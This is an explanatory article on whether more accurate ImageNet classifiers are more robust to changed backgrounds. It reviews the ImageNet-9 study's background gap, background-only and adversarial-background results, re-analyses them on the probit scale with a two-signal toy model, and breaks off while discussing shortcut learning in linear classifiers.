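# Does higher ImageNet accuracy make image classifiers more robust to changed backgrounds?

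## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on the background?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what it shows, such as "ship" or "cow". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a large set of labelled photographs instead of following rules written by a programmer. In those photographs, ships usually appear with water and cows with grass, so a network can come to rely on the background as well as the object. Such a network may do very well on typical photographs but mislabel a ship on a lawn.

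To test whether classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy rely less on the background, we need to specify how we measure that reliance, because "relying on the background" can refer to several different measurements.

### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

The standard test is ImageNet. The name can refer to a database of labelled photographs, but researchers usually mean the benchmark from a yearly competition that used part of the database. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in the full database, spread over 21,841 categories. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "a model trained on ImageNet" typically learned from the competition's 2012 dataset, which has 1,000 categories. Of these, 118 are dog breeds and only three belong to the "person" branch (groom, baseball player and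 scuba diver). The benchmark has about 1.28 million training photographs and a validation set of 50,000, which researchers commonly use to report results. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has a single label.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is correct. AlexNet, an early and influential network, gets about 58%. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) compares 40 classifiers with accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, top-1 accuracy measures *in-distribution accuracy*.

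### Why training rewards the scene around the object

A network starts training with more or less random internal numbers, called weights. It computes a score for every label on a training photograph, and a formula called the loss turns those scores into a single number, which is large when the correct label scores badly. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. The loss does not depend on which pixels led to the scores. If water makes "ship" more likely, weights that respond to water lower the loss, just as weights that respond to hulls and funnels do. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) write in *Noise or Signal* that a model in this setting can improve by using "any generalizing correlation" between images and labels.

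In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It fell to random guessing once the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. A test set from the same source could not have revealed this. ImageNet has the same limitation, because the ships in its test photographs, like those in its training photographs, are mostly on water. In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet competition added a task in which the program must also draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues say its purpose was to test whether algorithms learn the object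 itself "rather than its image context".

A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the images a model learned from and those it is tested on. Moving every ship from water to grass is an extreme example. *Background robustness* is how little a model's accuracy falls under a distribution shift that changes only the background.

The link between ships and water is then a *spurious correlation*, meaning a regularity that predicts the label in the training data but can fail elsewhere. In statistics, "spurious" means that the relation is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, in 126 papers, was that it does not carry over to new data. Bell and Wang conclude that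 whether a correlation is called spurious depends largely on what the developer wanted. Their example is an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. Only the fish counts as relevant because the image is labeled "tench", though anyone describing the picture would mention the person first. Similarly, the link between ships and water is called spurious even though it is not accidental.

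Photographs of ships on grass are hard to find in quantity, so researchers often make them. A *composite image* is an object cut from one photograph and pasted onto the background of another. Researchers can use composites to compare a classifier's answers for the same ship on water and on grass. But pasting leaves rough edges and other traces, which can change a classifier's answer by themselves. To control for this, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and left out of the main tests any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800.

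### Background-only accuracy, the background gap and adversarial backgrounds

A classifier's *background-only accuracy* is how often it still gives an object's label after the object has been erased from the photograph, for example when a ship is removed and only the water is left. It measures how much information about the object's class the model can get from the scene. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased objects from ImageNet photographs and used software to fill the holes with plausible scenery. Six representative models gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. Their wrong labels also reflected some information about the class, since about a quarter of them were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. But a high background-only accuracy does not show that backgrounds cause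 errors, because it doesn't test whether the background misleads the model when the object is present.

The *background gap* is the accuracy a model loses when objects appear on backgrounds from random classes instead of their own. It is measured on two sets of composite images with the same objects. In the first set, each ship is pasted onto the background of another ship photograph. In the second, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so the ship might appear on grass. If a model is right on 90% of the first set and 80% of the second, its background gap is 10 percentage points. Both sets contain pasted objects, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should largely cancel out the effect of pasting.

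An *adversarial background* tests the worst case. It is found by searching many backgrounds for one that makes a given model name the background's class instead of the object's, so that the ship on grass is labeled a cow. The result depends heavily on how many backgrounds are tried. If each background has a 1% chance of fooling the model on a given object, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A model can therefore lose little accuracy on average and still be open to attack on almost every object.

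As models improve, background-only accuracy can also rise while the background gap shrinks. Suppose two classifiers can answer only "ship" or "cow", and each multiplies the odds it gets from the object by the odds it gets from the background. For the weaker classifier, grass favours "cow" by 20 to 1 and the ship's shape favours "ship" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for "cow", so it gets a ship on grass wrong. The stronger classifier has learned more about scenes and far more about ships, so grass favours "cow" by 50 to 1 but the ship's shape favours "ship" by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are 20 to 1 for "ship", which is correct. The stronger classifier therefore gets more from the background when there is no object, but is misled less by the background when there is one. Real networks do not multiply odds this neatly, but Xiao and colleagues reported this combination among ImageNet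 classifiers in 2020.

### Context as legitimate evidence

By the same arithmetic, a classifier that ignored backgrounds completely would not obviously be better. If fog hides most of the ship, its shape may favour "ship" by only 2 to 1. The water around it is then the best evidence available, and outside the laboratory that evidence is usually right.

People use the background to recognize objects, especially when the object is small or blurred. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. For the smallest objects, about one degree of visual angle across, accuracy was 4.7 times as high when the whole scene was visible as when only the object was. For the largest objects, the ratio was 1.1. *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* (Wischnewski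 and Peelen, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which people correctly identified degraded objects more than 70% of the time within their scenes, but only 37% of the time in isolation. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that in very low-resolution images, people who saw only the context did about as well as people who saw only the object.

Classifiers also benefit from the background. When Bersch and colleagues placed ImageNet objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from the pictures looking strange rather than from the missing information, though the loss was similar for all three backgrounds.

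Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background spurious. In one of their examples, the surroundings help to identify a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. In another, the surroundings of a cheetah in South Africa after a snowfall wrongly suggest a snow leopard. In their experiments, a classifier that is given only the object loses accuracy on ordinary photographs, while one that is given the full image does worse when the background is unusual. Their method runs both and chooses between the two answers based on how confident each classifier is. Relying on the background mainly when the object is unclear seems a more sensible aim than not using it at all. Composites with randomly chosen backgrounds test only part of this, because their backgrounds carry no useful information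 and relying on them can only hurt accuracy.

### Early evidence from 2017 and 2018

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017) tested how much a network could learn from backgrounds alone. They blacked out everything inside the boxes that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around objects. They also discarded training images whose object took up more than half the frame, which left 289,031. AlexNet, trained on these images, reached 14.4% top-1 accuracy on the 1,000 classes.

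Zhu and colleagues then merged the classes into 127 broader ones so that people could take the same test. When the objects were blacked out, leaving only the background, the network scored 41.7% and the volunteers 18.4%. When the objects were cropped from the images and shown alone, the volunteers scored 81.3% and a network trained on such crops scored 75.3%. Zhu and colleagues took this to mean that people and networks recognise images by different mechanisms. The background comparison is not quite fair, though, because the network was trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out pictures and the volunteers were not. The black box also shows the size and proportions of what it covers.

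In the same study, an AlexNet trained on whole photographs scored 3.8% on the blacked-out pictures. The 14.4% therefore measures how much class information a network can get from backgrounds when trained to extract it, which is more than an ordinary network gets. The black boxes were new to the ordinary network and probably lowered its score, so 3.8% may well underestimate how much it gets from backgrounds.

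*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tests what happens when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place, which Zhu and colleagues did not test. It opens with what has become the standard example, a commercial recognition service that labels a cow correctly in an Alpine pasture but misses it on a beach. The beach pictures are anecdotes, but the paper's measurements come from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) at 20 places in the American Southwest. Because each camera stays put, its background hardly changes, and a network can easily learn the place along with the animal.

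Beery and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on camera-trap photographs from ten of the locations. It named the wrong animal in 19.1% of images taken at those locations on days left out of training, and in 41.0% of images from new locations. When they repeated the experiment with images cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Removing most of the scenery more than halved the errors, but the error rate at new locations was still over twice that at familiar ones. Some scenery remains in the crops, so background may explain part of this difference. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary between locations, and their effects cannot be separated from that of the background using photographs like these. This is the main argument for using composites, even though they look artificial. *WildIng* (2026)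 uses the camera-trap data, together with images from the African savanna, to evaluate animal recognition across regions.

### Comparing gains at different levels of accuracy

Finally, equal gains in percentage points do not mean the same thing for every model. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model at 90% has much less room to improve than one at 50%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by plotting accuracies on the *probit scale*, which uses the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹. It replaces each accuracy with the point that has that share of the area under a standard bell curve to its left.

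On this scale, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25, 90% becomes 1.28, and 93.8% becomes about 1.53. The rise from 50% to 60% is therefore the same size as the rise from 90% to 93.8%, about 0.25.

Suppose a weak classifier gets 60% of ships right on water and 50% on random backgrounds, while a strong one gets 93.8% and 90%. The background gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3.8, but on the probit scale it stays at about 0.25. People affected by the classifier's mistakes will care about the gap in percentage points, because a smaller one means that changing the background causes fewer extra errors. Anyone who wants to know whether the stronger classifier handles backgrounds differently or is just better at everything has reason to look at the probit scale as well.

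## What did the ImageNet-9 study measure and find?

*Noise or Signal* is the source of the claim that more accurate classifiers gain more from backgrounds but lose less accuracy when backgrounds are misleading. Xiao and colleagues posted the paper in June 2020 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2021. They asked how much of the progress on ImageNet had come from exploiting backgrounds, and whether misleading backgrounds had become less of a problem as classifiers improved. They built ImageNet-9, a group of test sets that show the same objects against different backgrounds, and tested existing classifiers on it.

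### Building the test sets

Xiao and colleagues first used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, to merge 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The classes differ a lot in variety, with 116 labels in "dog" and only 16 in "fish". They merged the labels because they needed to know roughly where an object was to cut it out of a photograph, and too few ImageNet photographs have a box drawn around the object to fill 1,000 separate classes.

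The researchers kept only photographs with exactly one bounding box and balanced the classes. This left 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each class, for a total of 4,050 test images. They called the unaltered photographs Original and made seven altered versions of them.

Three versions remove the object. The simplest blacks out the whole box around it, as Zhu and colleagues had done in 2017. But a black rectangle is an unusual input for a network, so Xiao and colleagues also made *Only-BG-T* (the T stands for "tiled"). They repeated the largest horizontal or vertical strip of background outside the box until it covered the whole frame, then used the result to fill the box. They chose this crude method over software that paints in plausible scenery because such software has learned its own associations and might, for example, fill a hole in a flower with an insect. They also dropped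 photographs in which the box covered more than 90% of the image, and removed by hand any test images that still showed the object, such as a second dog outside the box. The third version blacks out only the object's own pixels, so its silhouette remains visible.

For composites a box is too coarse, because its corners contain scenery. Xiao and colleagues therefore used GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a box and works out the object's outline from differences in colour. They removed test images where the outline was very bad or took in a lot of background. One version puts the cut-out object on plain black. The other three paste it onto a tiled background from another photograph:

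- In *Mixed-Same*, the background comes from a random photograph of the object's own class.
- In *Mixed-Rand*, it comes from a random photograph of a random class.
- In *Mixed-Next*, it comes from the next class in a fixed order, and the last class takes its backgrounds from the first. If the order is the one given above, every dog gets a bird's background.

Mixed-Rand backgrounds carry no information about the object. Mixed-Next backgrounds always point to a wrong class, and always to the same one.

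A classifier trained on ImageNet answers with one of its 1,000 labels, and the answer counts as correct if the label belongs to the right class of the nine. Mistaking a beagle for a bloodhound is therefore not an error, so scores on the original photographs are much higher than ordinary ImageNet scores. In one example from the study, ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, answered "insect" when given the full photograph of an insect and when given only its background, but got the insect wrong on a plain black background.

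Researchers still use these test sets. *DECAF* (You, 2026) used them to test a method for explaining how models respond to altered images. It ran 72 models, including 24 off-the-shelf ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-9 suited the purpose because its composites change the background while keeping the object the same.

### Why Mixed-Same is the control

The background gap is the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same, where the background comes from the right class, to Mixed-Rand, where the background's class is switched. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, so its background gap is 6.0 percentage points. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs gives a larger drop of 19.9 points, but 13.9 of those are lost even with a background from the right class, which gives no misleading information about the class.

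Besides the traces of pasting, Xiao and colleagues wanted to control for scraps of the original background left around the cut-out object, which may raise accuracy. Both composite sets contain the same scraps. The study also found that a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on images with the object removed, about twice the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. The size of the filled-in box is apparently a clue to the removed object.

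A background from the right class can still be a poor match, such as a living room behind a sled dog. The accuracy loss between the original photographs and Mixed-Same therefore includes some effect of mismatched scenery as well as the effect of pasting, and the background gap leaves out this scenery effect. The gap is also slightly too small because, if all nine classes are equally likely in Mixed-Rand, one background in nine comes from the right class by chance. The accuracy loss from a background that is always from the wrong class is then 9/8 of the gap, or 6.75 points instead of 6.0 for ResNet-50. This factor is the same for every model, so it does not affect comparisons between them.

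A more serious problem for such comparisons is that pasting hurts some models more than others. MobileNet-v3, the weakest ImageNet classifier in the study's main table, loses 21.3 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, while the strongest, DPN-92, loses 11.4. A network that handles rough edges poorly gets less evidence from the object and may rely on the background more than it would in a real photograph. Part of a weak model's large gap could therefore come from the pasting. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) also gives the gap as a percentage of Mixed-Same accuracy, which at least accounts for differences in that accuracy between models.

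### Results for five ImageNet classifiers

Xiao and colleagues' main table includes five networks trained on ImageNet. MobileNet-v3 is a small network designed for phones, and EfficientNet-b0 is the smallest of a family built to get high accuracy with little computation. WRN-50x2 is a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers, and DPN-92 combines two ways of connecting layers. The gap is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

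| Model | ImageNet | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9 | 91.0 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2 | 95.6 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| WRN-50x2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | 80.0 | 96.8 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |

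From the first row to the last, ImageNet accuracy rises by 12.1 points, background-only accuracy (the Only-BG-T column) rises by 4.9 points, and the background gap falls by 5.8 points. The background-only scores are above chance, which is about 4% here rather than the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. Chance is lower because these networks choose among 1,000 labels, and 630 of those belong to none of the nine classes.

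Neither measure changes steadily as ImageNet accuracy rises. EfficientNet-b0 is much more accurate than MobileNet-v3 on ImageNet but less accurate when shown only backgrounds. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap, although two of the other networks are more accurate on ImageNet.

With 4,050 test images, the gaps should vary somewhat by chance. Each accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is larger the closer the accuracy is to 50%. A gap is the difference between two accuracies, so its standard error is about one point, and probably less because both composite sets use the same objects. Chance in the choice of test images could easily explain the 0.9-point difference in gap between WRN-50x2 and DPN-92, but not the overall fall from 13.6 to 7.8 points.

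Sampling error also doesn't explain why the gap drops from 11.9 points for EfficientNet-b0 to 6.0 for ResNet-50. Their ImageNet accuracies differ by only 0.4 points. Between MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet-b0, ImageNet accuracy rises by 9.3 points, but the gap falls by only 1.7. Most of the improvement in the table therefore occurs between two networks that are almost equally accurate. Something other than accuracy, perhaps network design or training, must account for much of the difference between those two.

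Across the five networks, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of −0.76 with the gap and 0.41 with background-only accuracy. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, which with five data points requires a correlation larger than about 0.88 in either direction. Without MobileNet-v3, the correlation with the gap shrinks to −0.34.

Even the closest comparison, between ResNet-50 and WRN-50x2, which share a basic design, doesn't show a consistent effect. The wider network, WRN-50x2, is 0.9 points more accurate on ImageNet and classifies more images correctly from backgrounds alone, which fits the claim. Contrary to the claim, its gap is also 2.7 points larger, a difference of about twice its standard error. When Xiao and colleagues trained the two designs on ImageNet-9 data, the wider one had the smaller gap, 12.6 points against 14.3.

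### The trend lines

The stronger support for the claim comes from a graph in which Xiao and colleagues plot accuracy on the altered images against ImageNet accuracy for a range of architectures, with a line of best fit for each test set. All the lines rise, so more accurate networks do better on all three sets of composites and on Only-BG-T, where the object is missing. The line for Only-BG-T rises more slowly than the others, and the lines for Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand draw closer together as ImageNet accuracy increases.

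The first and last rows of the table give a rough idea of the rates. Between them, ImageNet accuracy rises by 12.1 points, accuracy on Mixed-Same by 15.7 and accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 21.5. The background gap shrinks because accuracy rises faster when the background is random than when it fits. Accuracy on the original photographs starts at 91% and rises by only 5.8 points, so a test on ordinary photographs of the nine classes would have shown little difference between networks that differ a great deal on composites.

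Xiao and colleagues report only the direction of these trends, with no slopes or confidence intervals in the text. Without them it is hard to say how far an individual network is likely to fall from the line, and the table suggests that it can be quite far. The trends are more useful for describing groups of networks than for predicting the effect of replacing one network with another.

Xiao and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise in background-only accuracy. Networks may need backgrounds to reach their reported accuracy, or something in their design and training may bias them towards background features they could do without. In the second case, developers who want a network to ignore backgrounds may have to train for that explicitly. The researchers take the narrowing gap to suggest that a classifier might become insensitive to backgrounds without losing accuracy on the benchmark.

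### Do better models depend on backgrounds more or less?

The study's abstract and introduction appear to disagree. In the abstract, Xiao and colleagues write that "more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less". In the introduction, they write that such models "exploit background correlations more" but are also more robust when the background changes. The abstract published at ICLR keeps the original wording.

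The two statements are about different measurements. "Exploit" refers to background-only accuracy, which rises with ImageNet accuracy. "Depend", as the paper's abstract uses it, can only refer to the accuracy lost when the background changes, since that is the measurement that falls as ImageNet accuracy rises. Both statements can be true of one network, as they are of the stronger of the two ship-and-cow classifiers.

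The study uses "dependent" more broadly elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues call networks trained on ImageNet less dependent on backgrounds than networks trained on ImageNet-9 data because they have smaller gaps and also do worse on backgrounds alone. Among ImageNet networks, however, as accuracy increases, the gap shrinks but performance on backgrounds alone improves, so "less dependent" no longer fits both measurements. The introduction's wording is a safer summary than the abstract's, which might lead someone who read only the abstract to conclude that better classifiers make less use of backgrounds, when the trend lines show that they make more.

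### A second study from the same month

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) independently reached much the same conclusion and gave the two measurements separate names. "Background influence" is how well a network does when the object is hidden, and "background invariance" is how well its accuracy holds up when the background is replaced. They tested 32 networks on 31,801 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, excluding those where the object took up less than 5% or more than 70% of the image.

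To measure the background's influence, they covered the object with a white patch and had each network choose from all 1,000 labels. Of the seven networks they report in detail, the least accurate, ResNet-18, was right on 74.3% of the unaltered photographs and 0.89% of the covered ones. The most accurate, a very large ResNeXt network, was right on 87.4% and 5.88%. Across the seven networks, accuracy on the covered photographs rises with accuracy on the unaltered ones, except for one reversal of 0.03 percentage points. This rise is much steadier than the one in ImageNet-9's five-network table, and it covers a higher range of accuracies.

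To measure invariance, Sehwag and colleagues replaced the background with plain white or with a texture. All the networks lost a lot of accuracy, but the more capable ones lost less. The loss also depended on the type of background. On VOC12, a smaller collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textured ones.

The evidence for the second half of the claim is weaker than it looks. White and textured backgrounds remove helpful scenery but do not suggest a different class, so the test does not show whether better networks are harder to mislead. The test also has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so a network could appear more invariant because it copes better with cut-out objects on strange backgrounds, regardless of how it uses scenery.

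The result on influence has a different weakness, which is that the boxes in ImageNet sometimes miss part of what they should cover. In a picture of several ants, for instance, some may remain visible after the others are hidden. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge this and compare each network with ResNet-18, assuming that such errors affect every network. But a better network may be better at detecting the leftover ants, which would raise its score without any greater use of the background. This is less of a concern for ImageNet-9, because its test images were checked by hand. The two studies complement each other, since Sehwag and colleagues tested more networks and the ImageNet-9 study has better controls.

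### Photographs that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also found that about 35% of photographs needed their background to be classified correctly, in the loose sense that the network got the original photograph right but got the same object wrong in Mixed-Rand. The 35% includes both photographs whose background alone is enough for the right answer and photographs for which neither the object nor the background alone is enough.

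The opposite happened in only about 3% of photographs, where the original background led the network to a wrong answer that it avoided with a random background. Backgrounds therefore help this network far more often than they hurt it in ordinary photographs.

Both figures come from a network trained only on about 45,000 unaltered ImageNet-9 photographs. It correctly classified 86.0% of the original test photographs, 73.8% of Mixed-Same and 53.6% of Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell by 32 points from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand, but about 12 of those points were already lost on Mixed-Same. Pasting therefore probably explains some of the photographs in the 35%, and the class of the background accounts for a loss of about 20 points.

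For networks trained on ImageNet, the accuracies in the table give a range for the share of photographs that a network gets right originally and wrong in Mixed-Rand. This share is at least the drop in accuracy between the two sets and at most the error rate on Mixed-Rand. It is between 34.9% and 43.9% for MobileNet-v3, between 19.9% and 23.7% for ResNet-50, and between 19.2% and 22.4% for DPN-92. The more accurate networks, ResNet-50 and DPN-92, clearly have fewer such photographs than MobileNet-v3, but their share is still about one in five.

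### The search for adversarial backgrounds

To test the worst case, Xiao and colleagues took each cut-out object and searched the backgrounds of other photographs for an adversarial one. They found one for 87.5% of objects (rounded to 88% in the ICLR abstract).

Some backgrounds fooled the classifier on many objects. The most effective insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, though most insect backgrounds fooled it on far fewer. At least one insect background worked on 66.55% of these objects, so the others added less than 15 points to the best one's total. The successes are therefore far from independent. The classifier mistakes some objects for insects on many of these backgrounds, but it never does so for about a third of them.

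The network in the search was a ResNet-50. For the insect results, Xiao and colleagues specify that it was trained on ImageNet-9L, a larger set with all the ImageNet photographs from the nine classes, with or without bounding boxes. The 87.5% appears to come from the same network. Its background gap is 14.3 points, compared with 6.0 for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier might well be harder to fool, so the 87.5% may not hold for ImageNet classifiers in general.

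The background search does not measure how often errors occur, since the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9L correctly classifies 75.6% of the composites in Mixed-Rand. The study did not run a matching search with backgrounds from the object's own class, so it is difficult to tell how much the composites' rough edges contributed to the errors.

Xiao and colleagues did not report results for the five ImageNet classifiers from the search for backgrounds that cause errors, or plot such results against accuracy. Their finding that more accurate models are more robust therefore applies to random and mismatched backgrounds, and it might not hold for backgrounds chosen to cause errors. Sehwag and colleagues left the worst case to future work. Repeating the search for each classifier would complicate the comparison because, as Li points out, each classifier would be tested on different images. Li's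 2026 experiment avoids this by using one group of classifiers to choose a hard background for each kind of object, then testing other classifiers on those combinations of object and background.

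## How can a model use backgrounds more and be fooled by them less?

The ship-and-cow example showed how a classifier can get more from backgrounds and yet be misled by them less, as Xiao and colleagues found for more accurate ImageNet classifiers. A fuller version shows how large the effect can be, and that a classifier can also become much easier to mislead as it becomes more accurate.

### A classifier with two sources of evidence

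The original example used fixed odds, so each classifier was either right or wrong about a ship on grass. To get accuracies, the evidence has to vary between photographs. Suppose ships and cows are equally common, and a classifier reduces each photograph to two numbers, one for how ship-like the object looks and one for how ship-like the background looks. The object number follows a normal distribution with mean *f* for ships and −*f* for cows. The background number is also normally distributed, with mean *b* for water and −*b* for grass. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently for a given class. A larger *f* means the object separates the classes more clearly, and a larger *b* means the background does.

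This illustration doesn't describe any real network, but *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used a similar model to generate training data for its experiments.

An object number of *x* gives odds of e^(2*fx*) to 1 for "ship", and a background number of *z* gives odds of e^(2*bz*) to 1. Multiplying the odds adds the exponents, so the best rule for training photographs is to answer "ship" if *fx* + *bz* is above zero. This rule gives more weight to the clearer source.

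For a ship on water, the total has a mean of *f*² + *b*² and a variance of *f*² + *b*² as well. The chance that it is above zero is Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) of the mean divided by the standard deviation. For a ship on grass, the background's part of the mean changes sign and the variance stays the same. If the object is missing, only the background number is left. The three accuracies, which are the same for cows, are:

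- with a matching background, Φ(√(*f*² + *b*²))
- with a conflicting background, Φ((*f*² − *b*²) / √(*f*² + *b*²))
- from the background alone, Φ(*b*)

The table compares three such classifiers. Accuracies are percentages, and the gap is the percentage-point difference in accuracy between matching and conflicting backgrounds, calculated before rounding.

| Model | *f* | *b* | Matching | Conflicting | Background only | Gap |
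|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 86.8 | 74.9 | 69.1 | 11.9 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.7 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 91.1 | 55.6 | 81.6 | 35.5 |

Model B extracts more information from backgrounds than Model A does, but a conflicting background reduces its accuracy far less because its gain in information from the object is even larger.

Model C also beats Model A on ordinary photographs, by 4.3 points, but all of its improvement comes from using the background. On conflicting backgrounds it does 19.3 points worse than Model A and only slightly better than guessing. When a new classifier scores higher on a test where backgrounds nearly always match, we can't tell from that score alone whether it has improved like Model B or like Model C.

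These backgrounds always match the wrong class, as in Mixed-Next. If backgrounds were chosen at random in a two-class task, half would match the right class, and the gaps would be half as large.

Model C isn't necessarily a bad classifier. Without the background, A and C would both score 84.1%, so a matching background adds 2.7 points for A and 6.9 for C. Ignoring the background would raise overall accuracy only if it conflicted in more than about 22% of photographs for A, 20% for C and 18% for B. When conflicts are rarer than that, using the background helps on average, even for C, but C will still misclassify nearly half of the photographs with conflicting backgrounds.

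### The ceiling effect

The gap falls by 93% between Model A and Model B, from 11.9 points to 0.9, partly because B makes so few errors on either kind of background that there is little room for a gap. On the probit scale, which does not compress differences near 100%, the gap falls by only 16%, from 0.45 to 0.38.

In this model the probit gap equals 2*b*² / √(*f*² + *b*²), so it narrows as object evidence (*f*) improves and widens as background evidence (*b*) improves. With B's object evidence, *b* could rise to about 0.76 before the probit gap exceeded A's, and the classifier would then be right 78% of the time from the background alone. The gap in percentage points would not exceed A's until *b* reached about 1.65, when background-only accuracy would be 95%. The gap in percentage points can therefore shrink even when the classifier gets far more information from backgrounds.

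A third comparison, the relative increase in error, gives the opposite result. When the background conflicts, A's error rate nearly doubles, from 13.2% to 25.1%, while B's nearly triples, from 0.5% to 1.3%.

### The ImageNet-9 gaps on the probit scale

The same conversion applies to the five ImageNet classifiers in Xiao and colleagues' main table. The last column below shows each network's error rate on Mixed-Rand divided by its error rate on Mixed-Same.

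| Model | Gap in points | Probit gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 13.6 | 0.362 | 1.45 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 11.9 | 0.369 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.0 | 0.211 | 1.34 |
| WRN-50x2 | 8.7 | 0.291 | 1.48 |
| DPN-92 | 7.8 | 0.295 | 1.53 |

From MobileNet-v3 to DPN-92, the gap falls by 43% in percentage points but only 19% on the probit scale, and the ratio of error rates rises slightly. The fall in points is about four times its standard error. The fall on the probit scale is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it. (As before, the true standard errors are probably smaller, because the test sets share their objects.)

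The correlation between the gap and ImageNet accuracy weakens from −0.76 to −0.50, and to only −0.10 without MobileNet-v3. ResNet-50 still has the smallest gap by a clear margin, so the ceiling effect does not explain its lead over the other networks.

Xiao and colleagues also trained five networks on ImageNet-9L, the larger set of photographs from the nine classes. From the least to the most accurate network, background-only accuracy rises from 41.5% to 45.7%, while the gap falls from 22.0 points to 13.0. The ceiling effect explains even more of that fall here. The probit gap stays nearly flat, at 0.61, 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.57, so there is little sign that the more accurate networks handle misleading backgrounds any differently.

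The more accurate ImageNet-9 networks are better when measured in percentage points, which matter most to people affected by the errors. The ratio of error rates is useful to someone who has planned around a classifier's usual error rate and needs to know how far off that rate could be.

The probit scale helps to show whether networks handle backgrounds differently or are just better overall. A theory of normally distributed data also predicts straight lines between ordinary and shifted accuracy on this scale. But the conversion is only exact for a two-class model like the one above, so small differences between the ImageNet-9 probit gaps mean little.

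### Why training picks up backgrounds when the object is enough

In the two-signal model, the background is useful because the object evidence is noisy. As *f* grows, the object alone gives nearly perfect accuracy and the background adds almost nothing. Most ships in ImageNet are easy to recognise by their shape, so we might expect a model not to learn to use the water.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why this does not happen. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results, on tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the object always reveals the class, while the background has only two values and usually matches the class. In their standard example, most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand.

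In the simplest version, all cows have the same object value and all camels have the opposite one. A classifier trained for long enough then gives the background no weight, however strongly the background correlates with the class. Correlation alone therefore does not explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, and Nagarajan and colleagues identified two further causes.

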